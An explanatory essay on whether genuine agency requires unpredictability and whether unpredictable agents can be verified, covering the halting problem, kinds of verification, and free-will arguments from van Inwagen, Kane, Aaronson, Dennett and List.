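# Does genuine agency require unpredictability, and can unpredictable agents be verified?

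## What do "agency", "unpredictable" and "verified" mean?

An agent is a system that uses information about its surroundings to choose actions in pursuit of its goals. People are agents, many animals surely are, and some software now fits the definition. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about how agency relates to prediction. Some hold that nobody can predict a real agent's behaviour, because if an observer could work out a system's every move beforehand, it would look more like clockwork than the author of its own acts. Others hold that agents are predictable because they act for reasons, so anyone who knows the reasons can usually foresee the act.

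The disagreement matters in practice because people often want to check an agent before they rely on it. If nobody can predict a real agent, it seems that nobody can check one in advance, and that any system that can be checked in advance is not a real agent. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defends the premise that real agents are unpredictable. It presents as a theorem the claim that genuine autonomy, meaning a system's ability to regulate itself and pursue objectives, implies unpredictability from the outside.

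The two halves of the dilemma are the same argument, read forwards and then backwards. It says that agency requires unpredictability, and that unpredictability makes verification impossible. Both steps depend on what the words mean. The argument succeeds only if the same sense of "unpredictable" works in both steps, so it would not be enough to find one sense that makes the first step plausible and a different sense that makes the second plausible.

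### Agency and determinism

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else, as when chemists speak of a bleaching agent. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* associates the standard conception with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Neither the conception nor the theory requires agents to be unpredictable. Someone who walks to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside is a clear example of an agent, and their behavior is fairly predictable.

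Daniel Dennett goes further and makes prediction the test of agency. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and he considers this appropriate when it supports successful predictions. By contrast, philosophers such as Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor locate agency in a power to initiate action, which an agent may use spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. Unpredictability fits this view best. A definition in terms of goals and information neither requires unpredictability nor excludes it.

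In the debate about free will, determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, 2004). Its opponents object that if determinism were true, nobody could act otherwise than they do, or nobody would be the ultimate source of their acts.

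For humans and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. They are easy to confuse, partly because the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained determinism in 1820 by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and every position in nature at one instant, and to which "nothing would be uncertain". Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of predictability. *Causal Determinism* distinguishes external from embedded prediction. Laplace's intelligence, at least if he had God in mind, makes an external prediction because it stands outside the world and does not affect it. A predictor that is part of the world makes an embedded prediction, and no such predictor could have enough computing power to forecast the whole future of a world like ours,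 whether or not that world is deterministic. Parts of an indeterministic world, however, could be very regular and so predictable.

### Five senses of "unpredictable"

To call a system unpredictable can mean that the past does not fix what it will do. The philosopher John Norton has a neat example, a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever. They equally allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, so no amount of information about the ball would help a predictor. (Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a properly Newtonian system. Quantum mechanics supplies the more usual example of indeterminism, though it too has a deterministic version, Bohmian mechanics.)

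Much more often, the past does fix the outcome, but the observer lacks the information to predict it. For coin tosses, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism cites experiments in which precise control of the starting conditions made the coin behave identically each time. Chaotic systems are especially hard to predict with incomplete information. On an ideal billiard table with a round obstacle, each collision with the obstacle amplifies any small difference in the ball's initial direction, until two paths that began almost together have nothing in common. Better measurement extends the forecast only somewhat.

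Even with complete information, working out what a process will do may take too long. A process is computationally irreducible when no method finds its outcome much more quickly than running it step by step. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes the limiting case, a program that already uses the fastest possible algorithm for its task. An observer who knows everything about that program still cannot get the result before the program finishes, unless they use a faster computer. The observer lacks only a shortcut and can still learn the result by waiting.

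A counterpredictive device is a system that does the opposite of any prediction it is shown. A simple one needs only a lamp, a switch, some wire and two buttons, "on" and "off", which a visitor uses to enter a prediction about the lamp. The circuit lights the lamp when the visitor presses "off" and keeps it dark when the visitor presses "on", so the visitor cannot enter a correct prediction. A technician who sees which button the visitor presses can still predict the lamp perfectly, as long as the device isn't shown the technician's prediction.

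"Undecidable" is a technical term for an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. *Physical unknowables* applies the idea to physics. If someone can embed a general-purpose computer in a deterministic physical system, then the general problem of forecasting that system is also unsolvable, even though each step from one moment to the next is computable. The unsolvable questions are about unlimited stretches of time.

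*Biological arrow of time* (2024) ranks undecidable dynamics as a more extreme kind of unpredictability than chaos, because it remains even when the observer knows the initial conditions exactly. This ranking is right as far as information goes, but it can mislead. Chaos can ruin a forecast for the next few minutes, whereas anyone who has the exact starting point and the rules of an undecidable system can compute its state after any definite number of steps, even a million.

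Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. An exact prediction gives each step, while a coarse-grained prediction gives a summary, such as who wins a game. An amateur playing a world chess champion cannot predict the champion's next move but can predict the winner with some confidence. However, a coarser description can also make prediction harder. If an observer records every 30 seconds which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in, the sequence will look thoroughly random. If the observer instead records every tenth of a second which two-centimetre-wide square the ball is in, the sequence is far from random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. A summary is easier to predict when many different courses of events lead to it, as many different chess games end in the champion's victory, but not when it depends on the details.

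### The halting problem

The claim that some questions are undecidable rests on an idealised computer, the Turing machine. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a device with a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. The same paper shows how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute, much as an ordinary computer runs any program loaded onto it.

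A Turing machine is idealised in that it never runs out of tape or time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes, a function can therefore be computable in theory yet need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The idealisation makes negative results strong, because if a Turing machine cannot compute a function, no computer anyone builds will compute it either.

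Some programs stop and others run for ever. The halting problem is to tell which, for every program and every input. No program can do this, and the proof is short. Suppose that some program $H$ could. Given the text of any program $p$ and any input $x$, $H$ would always finish and return

$$H(p,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ halts on } x,\\ 0 & \text{if } p \text{ runs for ever on } x.\end{cases}$$

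Now build a second program, $D$, that contains $H$ as a part. Given a program text $p$, $D$ first computes $H(p,p)$, which is the prediction of what $p$ does with its own text as input. Then $D$ does the opposite:

- if $H(p,p) = 1$, $D$ goes into an endless loop;
- if $H(p,p) = 0$, $D$ stops.

$D$ is a program, so we can run it on its own text. If $H(D,D) = 1$, then $D$ loops forever, and if $H(D,D) = 0$, then $D$ stops. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so $H$ cannot exist.

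Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program text, where each cell records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal cells show whether each program halts on its own text, and $D$ reverses every one of them. $D$ would therefore have to differ from every row of the table, including its own. Yet $D$ is a deterministic program only a few lines longer than $H$, with no goals of its own in any interesting sense.

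Strachey (1965) printed a version of the argument in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, where he wrote that he had forgotten the details of a proof Turing once gave him in a railway carriage. This proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks tend to credit with the theorem. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) shows that Turing worked with a strictly harder problem, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. According to the same paper, Stephen Kleene probably has priority for the halting result and Martin Davis named it, but giving Turing qualified credit is still perfectly reasonable.

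The theorem rules out only a single program that is right about every case in an infinite family, which is less than people often claim. A particular program either halts on a particular input or does not, so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will answer correctly. No single yes-or-no question is therefore undecidable, including any precise question about whether a particular agent, from a particular starting point, will ever do a certain thing.

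Finding out which constant answer is right can still be hard, and occasionally a given set of axioms is not enough. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* notes that for every formal system there is a machine that never halts, but the system cannot prove this. The system must be consistent, and its proofs must be mechanically checkable. A different system with stronger axioms may settle that machine's case.

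Real computers also have finite memory. A deterministic program running on one with no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat, so whether it halts is decidable in principle. In practice there can be far too many states to check, since a machine with a million two-state parts has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long.

### Four kinds of verification

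"Verified" is used as loosely as "unpredictable". In its strictest use, it means that someone has proved a property for all possible inputs. For example, in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) suggested definitions and intermediate steps to a theorem-proving program, which checked the proof that no program solves the halting problem. The general problem is unsolvable, but this one statement about all programs could still be proved.

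Proofs of this kind can also cover behaviour that nobody can predict. For example, a cart could run on a straight rail with a solid stop at each end, while a quantum device chooses every second whether it rolls left or right. If quantum events are indeterministic, the past does not fix the cart's next move. A short proof still shows that the cart never leaves the rail. Unpredictable behaviour can therefore be verified, at least in these senses of "unpredictable" and "verified". However, the proof applies only to a description of the cart, which would leave out faults such as a rusted stop.

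Testing yields something weaker, a statistical estimate. A tester runs the system in a sample of situations, counts the failures and infers a failure rate with some margin of error. Unpredictable individual outcomes don't matter much here, just as a few thousand tosses will show whether a coin is badly biased even though nobody can reliably predict a single toss. It matters more whether the sample resembles the situations the system will later run in, and whether failures are common enough to turn up in the sample.

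A checker can also judge each action or output as the agent produces it. Suppose a program finds the factors of large numbers by a method that nobody understands. Multiplying the factors together quickly shows whether this answer is right, but not whether the next one will be. This doesn't check the agent in advance, but it may serve the same purpose if the checker can judge each action and block any that fail before they do harm.

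The remaining kind is inspection of internal workings, which means reading a program's code or measuring what goes on inside a system while it runs. An inspector can establish by reading the code that it contains no instruction for opening a network connection. Inferring behaviour from the code is harder, because Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. An inspector who finds a component that seems to govern some decision still needs evidence that it does so in situations the inspector has not observed.

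## Can a predictable being be a genuine agent?

Agents in the broad sense, such as someone who walks to the fridge for a beer, can be predictable. People who say that real agents are unpredictable usually mean something more demanding, which philosophers call free will. Most of the philosophical discussion is about determinism rather than prediction, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to predictable agents, which makes a few of them much weaker.

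### Alternatives and ultimate sources

Philosophers who think determinism rules out free will require two things of a free agent. The agent must have alternatives, meaning that more than one course of action is really open at the moment of choice. The agent must also be the ultimate source of the act. An act that came from the agent's own wishes doesn't meet this condition if those wishes came entirely from genes and upbringing, which the agent did not control. Someone considering a job offer normally assumes both that they could accept or decline and that the decision starts with them.

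A person can be the source of an act without having had an alternative. In an example by Harry Frankfurt (1969), a man called Jones decides to do something terrible. Another man, Black, wants him to do it and will force him if it becomes clear that Jones will decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems fully responsible, and philosophers who accept this verdict tend to care more about the source of an act than about whether the agent had alternatives. Black's plan works only if he can predict Jones's decision, but being predictable doesn't make Jones less responsible either.

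Responsibility and free will are different, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns that whether determinism is compatible with free will is a separate question from whether it is compatible with moral responsibility.

### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together settle everything anyone does. Nobody can do anything about the remote past or the laws, so it seems nobody can do anything about what follows from them, including their own acts.

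Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, sets out the standard formal version. For any statement $p$, let $Np$ mean that $p$ is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether $p$. Let $\Box p$ mean that $p$ is logically necessary, and read the arrow as "if ... then". The argument uses two rules of inference:

- Alpha: from $\Box p$, infer $Np$. (Nobody has a choice about logical truths.)
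- Beta: from $N(p \rightarrow q)$ and $Np$, infer $Nq$. (If nobody has a choice about $p$, or about whether $p$ brings $q$ with it, then nobody has a choice about $q$.)

Let $P_0$ describe the complete state of the world at some time before anyone had a choice about anything, let $L$ state all the laws of nature, and let $P$ be any truth, such as "Ana ordered tea this morning."

1. $\Box((P_0 \land L) \rightarrow P)$. This follows from determinism.
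2. $\Box(P_0 \rightarrow (L \rightarrow P))$. This is step 1 rearranged.
3. $N(P_0 \rightarrow (L \rightarrow P))$. This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. $NP_0$. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. $N(L \rightarrow P)$. This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. $NL$. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. $NP$. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta, so nobody had any choice about Ana's tea.

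Beta fails on one natural reading of "choice", on which having a choice about a truth means being able to make sure that it is false. Suppose that Sara could toss a coin and doesn't. Let $p$ be "the coin does not land heads" and $q$ be "Sara does not toss the coin". Sara cannot make sure that $p$ is false, because if she tossed the coin it might land tails. She cannot make sure that "if $p$, then $q$" is false either, because the coin would have to land tails, and it might land heads. But she can make $q$ false by tossing the coin. So both of Beta's premises are true and its conclusion is false.

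The usual repair, which van Inwagen also adopts, is to say that nobody has a choice about $p$ only if nobody can act so that $p$ *might* be false. Sara can toss the coin and it might land heads, so on this reading $Np$ is false and the counterexample fails. *How to Make Beta Better* also defends van Inwagen's revised argument, using a logic of counterfactual conditionals to argue that the new version is valid and the original was not.

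The repair makes the premises stronger, and so easier to deny. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, the laws of nature only summarise what happens rather than forcing it to happen. The laws then depend partly on what people do, so it is no longer obvious that nobody can act so that the laws might be different. Gustafsson shows that only one of the two premises needs the stronger reading. A Humean may therefore have to claim that someone can act so that an actual law *would* be false. The world just before the act would be exactly as it really was, so the act itself would have to break the law, and nothing in the agent's character or deliberation would explain why they acted differently. Gustafsson thinks a Humean may be able to accept this, but it is a serious drawback.

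Other compatibilists object to the argument's notion of ability. They say Ana could have ordered coffee in the sense that she would have if she had wanted to, which is compatible with determinism.

None of the seven steps mentions prediction. If the argument works, a deterministic being lacks free will even if nobody could ever predict what it does. The argument doesn't rule out free will for an indeterministic being whose friends can predict her 99 times out of 100. Successful predictions would matter here only if they were evidence of determinism, and being able to guess a friend's drink is not evidence that physics is deterministic.

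### Kane's undetermined choices

Robert Kane is a libertarian about free will, meaning he holds that it exists and that determinism would exclude it. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he emphasizes most that an agent must be the ultimate source of its acts. If an agent's character explains an act, the agent must be partly responsible for having that character, and so for the earlier acts that formed it. This regress cannot go on forever, so Kane ends it with "self-forming actions", which are choices that nothing earlier determined and that shape the agent's later character.

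Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping to help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane suggests that this conflict disturbs her brain activity enough for tiny undetermined events to affect the outcome. She is trying to do both things at once, for reasons she really has. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded at something she was trying to do, so Kane considers the choice hers.

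Kane allows some free acts to be determined. The usual example is Martin Luther, who reaffirmed his criticism of the Church and supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Kane can accept that Luther's character left him no alternative at that moment, provided that Luther had formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. Anyone who knew Luther could have predicted what he would say. Even on this demanding theory, then, free agents may be predictable most of the time. They need to be unpredictable only at a few turning points, when an observer may still know which two options they are choosing between.

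### Aaronson's Knightian freedom

An undetermined event can still have precise odds. Nobody can tell when a given radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability very accurately, and nobody thinks the atom is free. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) therefore looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability, where nobody can attach odds to the outcome. He calls it "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risks with known odds. Aaronson thinks free will requires an agent's choices to be unpredictable in this way. He does not say that this is enough, and he accepts that the more metaphysical side of free will may lie outside science.

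Laplace's all-knowing intelligence does not worry Aaronson, since no such thing is available to make predictions. He worries about physical machines. If someone could scan a person's brain and then reliably forecast their choices, or just the right probabilities for each choice, he would see this as a real threat to that person's freedom. He distinguishes a weak compatibilism, on which free will is compatible with determinism, from a strong compatibilism, on which it is also compatible with an actual machine of this kind. The machine need not reveal its predictions beforehand, which would give the person a chance to defy them. It could leave them in a sealed envelope for the person to open afterwards. (Stephen Wolfram's proposal, that free will comes from computational irreducibility, concerns a different kind of unpredictability, which a completely deterministic machine could have.)

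People have Knightian freedom only if several conditions in physics and neuroscience hold. The early universe would have to have left quantum states to which no known law assigns probabilities. These states, which Aaronson calls "freebits", would have to survive undisturbed until they affected someone's brain. Nobody could measure them beforehand without disturbing them, because quantum mechanics does not allow perfect copies of an unknown state. The brain would then have to amplify their tiny effects until they changed a decision, for instance by affecting whether a channel in a nerve cell opens. Finally, a cruder description of the brain, such as a map of its nerve cells and the strength of their connections, must not be enough to predict the person.

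Nobody knows whether all of this is true. The last condition seems especially fragile, because a better scanner might one day refute it. Evidence could count against the proposal, which is a merit most theories of free will lack. The proposal also locates freedom in an unusual place, the universe's starting conditions, without changing the laws of physics.

It is harder to see why freedom should depend on any of this. If half of humanity turned out to have freebits in their brains and the other half did not, both halves would still deliberate in the same way, change their minds when they heard good arguments, and keep their promises about as often. Being predictable gives a person's enemies an advantage, and it also makes it easier for friends to plan with them. The enemies' advantage is a good reason to want to be unpredictable sometimes, but it does not show that predictable people fail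 to choose.

### The luck objection

Kane himself states the main problem for theories like his. If nothing determines whether an act happens, it seems to happen by luck, and it is hard to see how an agent can be responsible for it.

Van Inwagen turns this into a thought experiment. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its state one minute earlier and lets it run forward again, thousands of times. Suppose Alice lies in about half of the replays. What she will do in the next replay then seems to be a matter of chance. The original occasion did not differ from the replays in any relevant way, so her original choice seems to have been a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen still believes that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism, and he concludes that free will is a mystery.

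Ville Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues without relying on vague words like "chance" that indeterminism can make an agent respond less well to reasons. Suppose an agent correctly sees that the reasons favour option A over option B. If those reasons do not determine the choice, the agent may still pick B, which they have good reason not to want. A one-in-a-million probability of this would hardly matter, but any effect indeterminism does have makes the agent respond less well to reasons. Even if the agent still causes the act, they are no better off for causing something that goes against their own reasons.

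Alexander Pruss (2022) replies that the replays cannot show a lack of control. They might settle to a steady proportion of lies, come out the same every time, or never settle. Pruss argues that identical results would count against Alice's control, and that results which never settle would be neutral or count slightly against it. The possible results of a test cannot all count against the same hypothesis, so a steady proportion must be neutral or count in favour of control. This seems right if the replays are evidence. But van Inwagen can say he used them only to make his puzzle vivid. The puzzle is what Alice's control over her choice consists in, given that everything about her up to the moment of choice is compatible with either act.

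René van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, distinguishes four things that "chance" might mean in van Inwagen's argument: that an act is unpredictable, that it lacks determining causes, that the agent does not control it, or that no agent intended it. He finds that the argument fails on each of them. Only a lack of control or intention would obviously make an act unfree, and it takes a further argument to show that an agent does not control an unpredictable act. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016), in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, treat randomness as a feature of what a process produces, not of the process itself, so a random-looking series of choices may still consist of free ones. They add that this holds only if free will is possible, which they do not try to show.

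Kane has a more concrete reply. A man tries to break a glass table by bringing his arm down on it, but an undetermined event in his nerves makes it uncertain whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it was partly luck, because he was trying to break it. The example shows that people can be responsible for undetermined results. However, the man had already decided what to do, so luck affected only whether he succeeded, whereas in the alley it affects which of two things the businesswoman chooses. Seth Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish such choices from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free.

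Unpredictability also makes it harder to promise. Van Inwagen holds that libertarians who know that they are free cannot sincerely promise to do something if they assume that they would do it freely. *Can Libertarians Make Promises?* (2010) remarks that many readers will find this a surprising view for a libertarian. But his worry is understandable, because if Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that she will give away a friend's secret, whatever she now intends, she is in no position to promise to keep it. To make commitments, an agent must be able to predict herself to some extent.

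The luck objection suggests that unpredictability adds nothing to an agent's control, though it does not prove that unpredictable agents lack control. Knightian unpredictability seems to add none either, since an act does not become more the agent's own when nobody can state its odds.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett treats being predictable from what he calls the intentional stance as the mark of an agent. He contrasts this stance with two other ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts its behavior from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing how it is built. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what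 it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs and purposes. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's definition of an agent covers anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. On this view, there is nothing more to find out about whether the thing is an agent. Planets are very predictable but do not qualify, because ascribing goals to them does not improve on the predictions of physics. A being that nobody could ever predict in this way would not qualify either. Someone whose every movement depended on a coin toss would be completely unpredictable and hardly an agent.

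The philosopher Christian List gives a good example of what the intentional stance can do in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. On Monday a passenger asks a taxi driver to go to Victoria Station, and on Tuesday asks another driver to go to King's Cross. Both times the taxi gets there. A physicist looking for what the two journeys have in common would have to describe enormously complicated events in two brains and two cars, and might never find it. Someone who sees that each driver understood the request and had a reason to fulfil it can explain both journeys in a sentence and predict the next journey.

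Many people find it odd that a thing should be an agent just because it is useful to interpret it as one. List suggests using the same test more cautiously, treating successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive.

### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds a theory of free will on this foundation. A being has free will if it meets three conditions:

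- Intentional agency: it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List states the last condition as two counterfactuals. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. On his account, her intention caused the movement if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would have raised it in other similar circumstances in which she had the same intention. The exact state of her brain cells was also involved, but a slightly different state would also have raised the arm. Her intention therefore explains the movement better than any exact description of her brain does.

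Many compatibilists drop or weaken the demand for alternatives, but List keeps it. He also accepts that physics may be deterministic, so he has to explain where the alternatives come from. He answers that determinism holds or fails at a particular level of description. Physicists may describe a person as a huge collection of particles in some exact micro-state. Psychologists describe the same person as having certain wants and beliefs, which is a macro-state. Many micro-states can realise the same macro-state, just as many arrangements of molecules give a room the same temperature.

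Suppose Ana is in a café. She likes both tea and coffee but slightly prefers tea, and she knows that the café has both. These facts make up her macro-state. Suppose also that just two micro-states, $m_1$ and $m_2$, could realise it, and that they differ only in a tiny detail of her brain.

| Ana's micro-state | Ana's macro-state | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | likes both, slightly prefers tea | orders tea |
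| $m_2$ | likes both, slightly prefers tea | orders coffee |

At the micro-level, everything is deterministic, because each micro-state leads to exactly one outcome. At the macro-level, the same state of mind can lead to either drink. More generally, write $T(s)$ for the micro-state that follows $s$, and $\sigma(s)$ for the macro-state that $s$ realises. A macro-state leaves more than one thing open when it has two realisations, $s$ and $s'$, for which

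$$\sigma(s) = \sigma(s') \quad\text{but}\quad \sigma(T(s)) \neq \sigma(T(s')).$$

List holds that this is the right level for questions about what people can do. Psychology and economics describe people as choosing between options, and nobody has explained human behaviour well without doing so. He thinks we should therefore accept that the options are real, just as we accept that unemployment is real although it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

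The example also shows how an agent can be predictable and still have alternatives. Suppose Ana's macro-state has 100 equally common realisations, and 97 of them lead to tea. A friend who knows her tastes will predict her order correctly 97% of the time. Someone who knows her exact micro-state will always be right. In both cases she has alternatives in List's sense. List says that free will is consistent with predictability, and uses himself as an example. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order it at a restaurant, but the choice is still his.

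List concedes that determinism at the level of agency would refute free will. If all 100 realisations led to tea, and the same were true of everyone's choices, then people's psychological states would guarantee what they did and there would be no alternatives. So perfect prediction from physics threatens his theory less than a perfect science of psychology would. But a friend who has always predicted someone correctly so far has not shown that such a science exists, because the person may have had other options and never taken them.

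List also applies the theory to AI systems. A simple chess program seems to choose the best available move, but describing it as a mechanism that turns one position into the next works just as well, so he sees no reason to ascribe free will to it. He thinks a system may have free will if it is so complex that nobody can in practice explain it without ascribing beliefs and goals to it. He recognises that critics doubt whether language models have stable beliefs, since the models may give inconsistent answers to different users. He also argues that people who want AI systems they can understand have a reason to build them with stable states that work like beliefs and goals. Contrary to the supposed conflict between agency and predictability, such systems would be both easier to predict and more like agents.

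### Objections to List's account

One objection is that the alternatives in the café only reflect ignorance. Ana is really in $m_1$ or in $m_2$, and an observer who knew which would see that she had only one option. List answers that this merely repeats that the micro-level is deterministic, which he has already granted. Macro-level indeterminism means that the macro-state does not fix what happens next, and learning about the micro-state doesn't change that. He also points out that there may be no lowest level. In work with Marcus Pivato, he showed that it is logically consistent for a world to have an endless series of levels, with determinism at every other one. In such a world, it would make no sense to ask whether the world was "really" deterministic.

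Kokko thinks that the theory may combine the worst of both views. The world still allows only one outcome, so anyone who found determinism threatening will still find it threatening. And if the psychological description includes everything that matters to the choice, indeterminism at that level means that Ana might act against all her reasons, which is the luck objection again. In joint work with Wlodek Rabinowicz, List replies that several acts may be possible for an agent who endorses only one of them, and that an act is free when the agent does it because they endorse it. Kokko answers that if the whole process is indeterministic, the agent may still fail to do what they endorse.

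Kokko suggests letting the agent's reasons determine the choice and placing the indeterminism elsewhere in the psychological description. For example, if a description of Ana covers which drinks she can afford and reach but not how she weighs them, it allows both tea and coffee. Once it includes how she weighs them, only tea may remain. In one sense, then, she still has options to deliberate about, and she doesn't have to be unreliable to have them. She is also entirely predictable to anyone who knows her reasons well enough, which seems right.

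*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticizes List on different grounds, arguing that his conditions capture only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human control. According to the paper, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which in turn requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility requires still more. If people confuse these three, developers may start to say "the system decided, not us" when something goes wrong.

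The worry about developers is reasonable, but List does not conflate autonomy with responsibility. He says free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which he thinks animals lack. The paper also accuses him of treating descriptions of beliefs and goals as just convenient summaries, when he argues at length that they pick out real causes. A better point in the critique comes from Kane. If a developer chose a system's goals, the system is not the ultimate source of what it does, however cleverly it pursues them. List would reply that nobody chose their whole character either. The disagreement is then about whether we should require an ultimate source, which has little to do with whether anyone can predict the system.

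### What people and philosophers think

Both sides claim that common sense supports them. Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner tested this in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006). They asked American undergraduates who had not studied the subject to imagine a supercomputer that has complete information about the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a particular bank at 6 pm on a particular day in 2195, and he does. Of the students who read this story, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said that he was to blame for it. Other students read versions in which the computer predicted that he would save a child or go jogging, and 68% and 79% of them, respectively, said that he did so freely.

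Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter (2014) later gave several hundred students at Georgia State University stories about brain scans. In one, a woman called Jill wears a scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions, including how she votes, with perfect accuracy, even when she tries to outwit them. In one version of the story, 87% of students said that Jill still had free will, and most thought that such technology was possible. The students were much more bothered when the scientists could also use the technology to change her decisions.

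Other experiments are less favourable to compatibilists. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when they described a particular man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible. It isn't clear which answer people would stand by. Strong feelings about a crime may distort their judgement, or a concrete case may help them understand the question.

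Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2010) offered an explanation that favours compatibilism. Many participants who said that determinism rules out responsibility also agreed that, in a deterministic universe, what people want and decide has no effect on what they do. Determinism does not imply this, because wants and decisions can help cause an act even if earlier events caused them. These participants may have denied responsibility because they thought decisions would have no effect, rather than because decisions would have earlier causes.

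People can also misread the stories in the opposite direction. Nadelhoffer, one of the supercomputer study's researchers, worked with David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Nichols on a 2020 study, which found that many participants who gave apparently compatibilist answers had not accepted that the story was deterministic, and still assumed that the character might do something else. If so, the 76% figure is weak evidence that people think free will is compatible with determinism. It may not even show that they think free will is compatible with perfect prediction, since some participants may have imagined a very reliable computer that could still be wrong.

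List notes that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers favoured compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. About 19% favoured libertarianism and 11% thought there is no free will. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about prediction, and a compatibilist could agree with Aaronson that an actual prediction machine would threaten free will. But most of the usual arguments for compatibilism apply to predictable agents too. If acting freely means acting on one's own reasons, it does not matter much whether someone else knew what those reasons would lead to.

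### Prediction through reasons and prediction that bypasses them

List's friends predict what he will drink by thinking about what he likes. Their method works only because his preferences affect what he orders, and if he took up wine, they would have to change their prediction. A night nurse, by contrast, might predict that a patient will sleepwalk at about two in the morning because the patient always does. The nurse need not know what the patient wants, and giving the patient an excellent reason to stay in bed would change neither the prediction nor the sleepwalking.

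Only the nurse's kind of prediction seems to threaten agency. The nurse can predict what will happen because the patient's reasons have no effect on it, and that lack of effect is the threat. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of someone with a severe compulsion, if an observer can tell that they will give in to it whatever they learn or decide.

Predictions from brain scans are harder to classify. The neuroscientists who predict Jill's vote may not know her opinions, but the brain activity they measure may be the physical form those opinions take. If a good argument had changed her mind, it would have changed her brain as well, and the scientists would have made a different prediction. In that case, her decision depends on her reasons even though their method leaves them out. Similarly, if the supercomputer calculates the future from the state of every particle, it has to calculate what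 happens in Jeremy's brain as he plans the robbery, even if it doesn't represent this activity as a plan.

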